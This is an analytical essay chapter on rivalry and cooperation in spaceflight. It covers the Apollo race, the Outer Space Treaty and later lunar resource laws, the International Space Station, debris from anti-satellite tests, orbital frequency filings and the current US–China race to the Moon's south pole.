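Spending had already fallen by 28% when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, partly because NASA had finished building most of the equipment. The race was to get there first, so winning it removed the main reason to continue. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and after December 1972 nobody travelled beyond Earth orbit until the Artemis II crew flew around the Moon in April 2026. Apollo is therefore good evidence that rivalry can make a state hurry, but offers little evidence that it makes a state keep expanding. A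 race for territory might last longer, since each new site would be another prize.

In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that the expense made sense only as a way to beat the Soviets, because "I'm not that interested in space". Ten months later he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, though Nikita Khrushchev's son later said his father had been growing more willing to accept. Kennedy died two months after the speech, and in December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with any other country without congressional consent.

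The Soviet Union did not formally commit itself to landing a person on the Moon until August 1964, when the United States had already been racing it there for three years. This fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, because each side's expectations of the other mattered so much. We can't tell whether a joint expedition would have worked, or whether Congress would have paid nearly as much for one.

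Commercial competition has probably done more to speed up spaceflight since about 2006, when NASA began paying companies to deliver cargo to its space station and let them choose the design. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of launching a kilogram at roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall because the Shuttle also carried people, but cheaper launches made large satellite networks affordable, which Apollo never did.

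### A Moon that nobody may claim

The Outer Space Treaty took effect in October 1967, less than two years before the first crewed Moon landing. Its second article forbids any country to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". Other articles ban nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and make each government responsible for what its companies do in space. A company therefore can't claim land that its government may not claim.

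The timing of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to it. Neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each gave up the right to claim territory that the other might have reached before it. The Treaty of Tordesillas also settled claims to unknown territory in advance, but it divided the territory between Spain and Portugal, while the 1967 treaty barred all countries from claiming any, including those that had no rockets.

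The Belfer Center notes that the treaty doesn't mention anti-satellite weapons, cyberattacks or satellites that stealthily approach others. The treaty also doesn't settle who owns ice once someone has mined it. Mining could be read as a form of appropriation, or as something like fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but no part of the ocean. Practice has favoured the second reading so far. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the Moon rocks they brought back, and in 1993 three specks of Soviet Moon dust sold at auction in New York for $442,500.

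In 1979 the United Nations tried to fill the gap with the Moon Agreement, which makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promise to set up an international system for sharing them once mining is about to become feasible. American supporters of space settlement lobbied hard against it, fearing that nobody would invest in a mine under rules that didn't exist yet. The agreement entered into force in 1984, after five countries had ratified it, although Belfer Center says it never did. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in 2024 left only 17 parties, none of which has sent people into space on its own rockets. Under the agreement, the countries most likely to mine the Moon would give up the most, with no obvious benefit in return.

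In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell whatever they extract in space, but disclaims American sovereignty over the places they extract it from. Luxembourg followed in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. NASA also arranged to buy small amounts of lunar soil from several companies, for as little as one dollar, to establish the practice of buying and selling it.

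These laws create a limited form of first-come ownership. The first company to reach a crater full of ice can own the ice it digs up, but not the ice still in the ground. The gold miners had to keep working a claim to hold it, which limited greed in a similar way, but others would respect the claim while they worked it. A company on the Moon would have to rely on something weaker, such as a promise from other countries to keep out of its way.

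### Partners who couldn't leave

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews shook hands in orbit. Engineers had designed the docking system so that either craft could take the active role. The flight showed that rivals could share sensitive technology safely, but it did little to bring the two countries closer. Plans for further joint missions faded as relations worsened, and American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

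The International Space Station is a much harder test. People have lived on it continuously since 2000, and the partnership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2014 NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. It had little choice, because from 2011 to 2020 only Russian spacecraft could carry its astronauts there.

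By 2022 SpaceX could carry American crews, so NASA no longer needed Russian seats. That July Russia said it would leave the International Space Station after 2024, but in the same month the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to staying until 2028. The station's design gives each side a reason to stay, because it relies heavily on Russian engines to keep it at the right height and gets most of its power from the American side. Europe and Russia could separate more easily on their Mars rover mission, and the European Space Agency dropped Russia from it within months of the invasion of Ukraine.

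The partners in the International Space Station remained dependent on each other through a war on Earth, because they had deliberately built the station that way and changing it would be expensive. This doesn't show that goodwill in space can survive such a war. Settlers around different stars would have so little to trade that they would not depend on each other unless someone arranged it.

The United States has avoided building any such dependence on China. Since 2011 a clause in its budget laws, known as the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies, unless Congress allows it or NASA certifies that the work carries no security risk. China has kept its own space station permanently crewed since 2022. It had planned a station since 1992, so the law can't be the only reason it built one. But if China had joined the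 International Space Station, each country would have had more to lose from a quarrel.

Even so, some basic coordination continues. In 2025 the Chinese space agency warned NASA that a Chinese satellite might collide with one of NASA's, and suggested that NASA keep its satellite on course while the Chinese one moved.

### Wreckage in shared orbits

Countries have been less careful when the harm falls mostly on others. Four have destroyed their own satellites with missiles to test or demonstrate a weapon. The table leaves out Soviet tests from the 1960s to the 1980s, which used a different method, and counts only pieces of debris large enough to track from the ground.

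| Year | Country | Approximate height | Tracked fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | United States | 530 km | about 285 |
| 2007 | China | 860 km | more than 3,000 |
| 2008 | United States | 250 km | about 175 |
| 2019 | India | 280 km | about 130 |
| 2021 | Russia | 480 km | more than 1,500 |

The height of the debris matters as much as the number of pieces. Thin air slows low fragments until they fall and burn up. Nearly all the fragments from 2008 and 2019 burned up within a few years, but many of the Chinese ones are higher and will stay in orbit for decades. After the Russian test, the seven people on the space station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their return spacecraft for several hours.

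A war in Earth orbit may resemble the stag hunt, but anti-satellite tests are closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A country that owns 5% of the satellites near the target gets all the benefit of demonstrating its weapon but suffers only about 5% of the damage from debris. In 2007 China had only a few dozen satellites. It now has more than a thousand, so the same test would hurt it much more. On this reasoning, restraint should grow as more countries put large numbers of satellites in the orbits their tests would pollute.

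In April 2022 the United States, whose companies own most of the world's satellites, promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Over the next two years more than 30 countries made the same promise. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling for such pledges, but China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. The pledge covers only these tests, so a country that makes it can still keep the missiles, jam satellites or blind them with lasers.

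A ban on deploying the weapons would be harder, because inspectors would struggle to decide what counts as a weapon. The Belfer Center points out that a craft that can approach, capture and repair a satellite can also disable it. This is Jervis's problem of telling attack from defence, and it already exists in low Earth orbit.

In 1962 an American nuclear explosion 400 km above the Pacific damaged several satellites, including British and American ones. The following year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in space. The superpowers could agree because such tests harmed the testing country's own satellites, and because detectors could pick up a nuclear explosion from very far away.

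### First come, first served

The allocation of orbits and radio frequencies is the closest thing in space to a working system of first-come ownership. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, keeps a register of which satellites may use which frequencies. Governments file on behalf of their operators, and for most frequencies, later filers must avoid interfering with earlier ones.

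Some people file long before they have any use for what they claim, as the race for farmland would suggest. In the late 1980s Tonga filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Tonga had no satellites. After other countries protested, it kept about half a dozen of the positions and rented them out. The Union requires operators to start using a filing within seven years. Since 2019 it has also expected the owners of large networks to launch a tenth of their satellites within two years after that deadline, half within five and all within seven. For some frequencies, it has reserved a share for every country, however late that country applies to use it.

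The system is both competitive and cooperative. Operators race to file under rules their governments agreed on, and they mostly obey those rules because interference would ruin the signal for both sides. Compliance is worst where someone wants to ruin the signal, as with the jamming of satellites near war zones.

The filings have recently grown much larger. In December 2025 Chinese organisations filed for about 200,000 satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million, about a hundred times as many as were operating in low orbit in mid-2025. These would run AI computations on solar power, since panels in a suitable orbit are in sunlight almost all the time. Google plans to test the same idea with two prototypes in 2027, and a Chinese company launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing network in May 2025.

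SpaceX's application describes the plan as a first step towards using the Sun's full power. It would be a very small step, since a million satellites using 100 kilowatts each would use 100 gigawatts in total, about half a percent of the power humanity uses. A Dyson swarm able to dominate the solar system would have to be billions of times larger. Companies also apply for far more satellites than they expect to launch, because filing is cheap and a rival might otherwise file first, so I would treat the million more as a claim on space in the queue than as a forecast.

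### The second race to the Moon

The American and Chinese governments both plan to land people near the Moon's south pole, where some crater floors never get sunlight and probably hold ice. Some nearby ridges are sunlit most of the time, which makes them good places for solar panels.

In an October update, NASA (2026) announced that Artemis III will test docking with two companies' landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and that Artemis IV will carry astronauts to the moon's surface in 2028. NASA had planned to land astronauts with Artemis III until it changed the mission in February, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA will choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers only after tests show which is better, as CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports.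 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the work is urgent because "strategic competitors" want a permanent presence beyond Earth.

China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. Global Times' *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026) describes a mission in which two rockets will separately launch the crew's spacecraft and the lander, and the two craft will then meet in orbit around the Moon. The designers have already tested the lander's landing and takeoff and the spacecraft's escape systems. In late November China's crewed space agency said a launch rehearsal would come next, followed by a test flight of the full rocket, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026).

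On current schedules, NASA is about two years ahead. In 2019 it was aiming to land in 2024, so in seven years it has moved only three years closer to a landing. At that rate, the two years left on its schedule would take nearly five, and Americans would land in about 2031. This calculation is crude, and NASA has since flown a crew around the Moon, but it shows why neither side can be confident of winning.

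The effort is also smaller than the word "race" suggests. NASA now gets about 0.4% of the federal budget, a tenth of its share in the 1960s. The pressure hasn't obviously made NASA reckless, since the revised plan adds a docking test before the landing. The chief designer of China's programme wants a long period of surveying before anyone uses the Moon's resources, though his government also plans a base by the mid-2030s.

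The United States and China are both recruiting partners. On 28 October, Vietnam became the 78th country to sign the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). China and Russia are planning an International Lunar Research Station, and in April 2025 China counted 17 countries and international organisations as members. The two numbers aren't comparable, because signing the Accords commits a country to principles that aren't legally binding, while the station is a construction project. The blocs also overlap, since Thailand and Senegal have joined both, and the European Space Agency has worked with both the United States and China.

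The Accords endorse the American view that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. They also propose safety zones, areas around a base or a mine where visitors should give notice and coordinate their plans. The purpose is reasonable, since Apollo 12's exhaust sandblasted an old American probe about 160 metres from where it landed. The zones are supposed to be temporary, no larger than the activity requires, and open to others.

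But a zone could also work as an undeclared claim to territory. Five zones in a row, each with a radius of 2 km, would span about the width of Shackleton crater, one of the main sites of interest at the pole. In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up work on a lunar nuclear reactor, and warned that the first country to build one could declare a "keep-out zone" that hampered the Americans. His warning suggests he didn't expect the treaty, which forbids this, to be enough to prevent it.

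China hasn't signed the Accords and has no duty to respect the zones they describe. But the Outer Space Treaty requires China and the United States to show due regard for each other's activities and to consult before causing harmful interference. The Wolf Amendment makes that consultation harder for NASA, though American diplomats could still negotiate with China.

### What sixty-odd years near Earth leave out

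All this activity has been within easy reach of the governments that paid for it. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. No one has stayed there longer than about three days, and the space station still depends on deliveries from Earth. Most of the money has come from taxpayers and from customers on the ground who want television, navigation or broadband.

No space settlement has founded another, so Hanson's selection effect has had no generations to act on. The record of spaceflight so far doesn't show whether fast settlers would outpace patient ones, or whether anyone could defend a star. If spaceflight stayed this dependent on Earth, most of the competitive premise would never apply.

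The record so far is more useful for judging what rivals do before they leave the solar system. If rivals have to agree on how to divide space before then, the negotiators will be in much the same position as the governments that wrote the 1967 treaty. Those governments agreed on rules that required them to give up little at the time, and on bans that none of them could have broken without hurting itself as well. They have done much worse at sharing anything valuable, both on the Moon and on the seabed.

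### Do early rules last?

Some early practices in space have lasted. When the first Soviet satellite passed over other countries in 1957, no government protested, and satellites have flown freely over every country since. No country has openly put a nuclear weapon in orbit or claimed part of the Moon.

80,000 Hours gives two reasons why rules made now could matter for much longer. First, a founding document can shape a society as it grows, as the US Constitution did while the population grew more than a hundredfold, by 80,000 Hours' count. Second, if settlement happens in a single burst of probes, the rules they carry could be locked in. 80,000 Hours calls the argument speculative and far from certain.

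The U.S. Constitution is an unusually favorable example, since Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 have lasted 19 years on average. Even in the American case, it took a civil war to settle whether states could leave, and that would be the first question for any settlement beyond its founders' reach.

Rules in space also change without anyone amending them. The 2015 law left the Outer Space Treaty unchanged but let American companies own the resources they extract, which many lawyers in 1967 would not have expected. Any country can leave the treaty with one year's notice. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on putting one there. Russia denied the accusation, but the episode suggests that even the treaty's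 clearest rule may hold only while no country sees much advantage in breaking it.

A rough calculation shows how little the treaty's age tells us about the distant future. Suppose we have no idea how far through its life it is. If it has lasted n years, the chance that it lasts at least m more is then

n / (n + m)

At 59 years old, the treaty has an even chance of lasting another 59 years, about a 37% chance of lasting another century, and less than a 6% chance of lasting another thousand years. The formula behind these estimates doesn't account for events that could end a real treaty, such as a gold rush.

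But the treaty may not need to last a thousand years. If probes leave in the next century and keep their original instructions, the treaty only has to influence those instructions. If settlement instead takes many generations, each with its own interests and the power to rewrite what it inherited, today's rules will probably have lost their influence long before anyone reaches another star. The early rules therefore matter most if expansion is sudden, which is also when a government would have the most to gain by breaking them.
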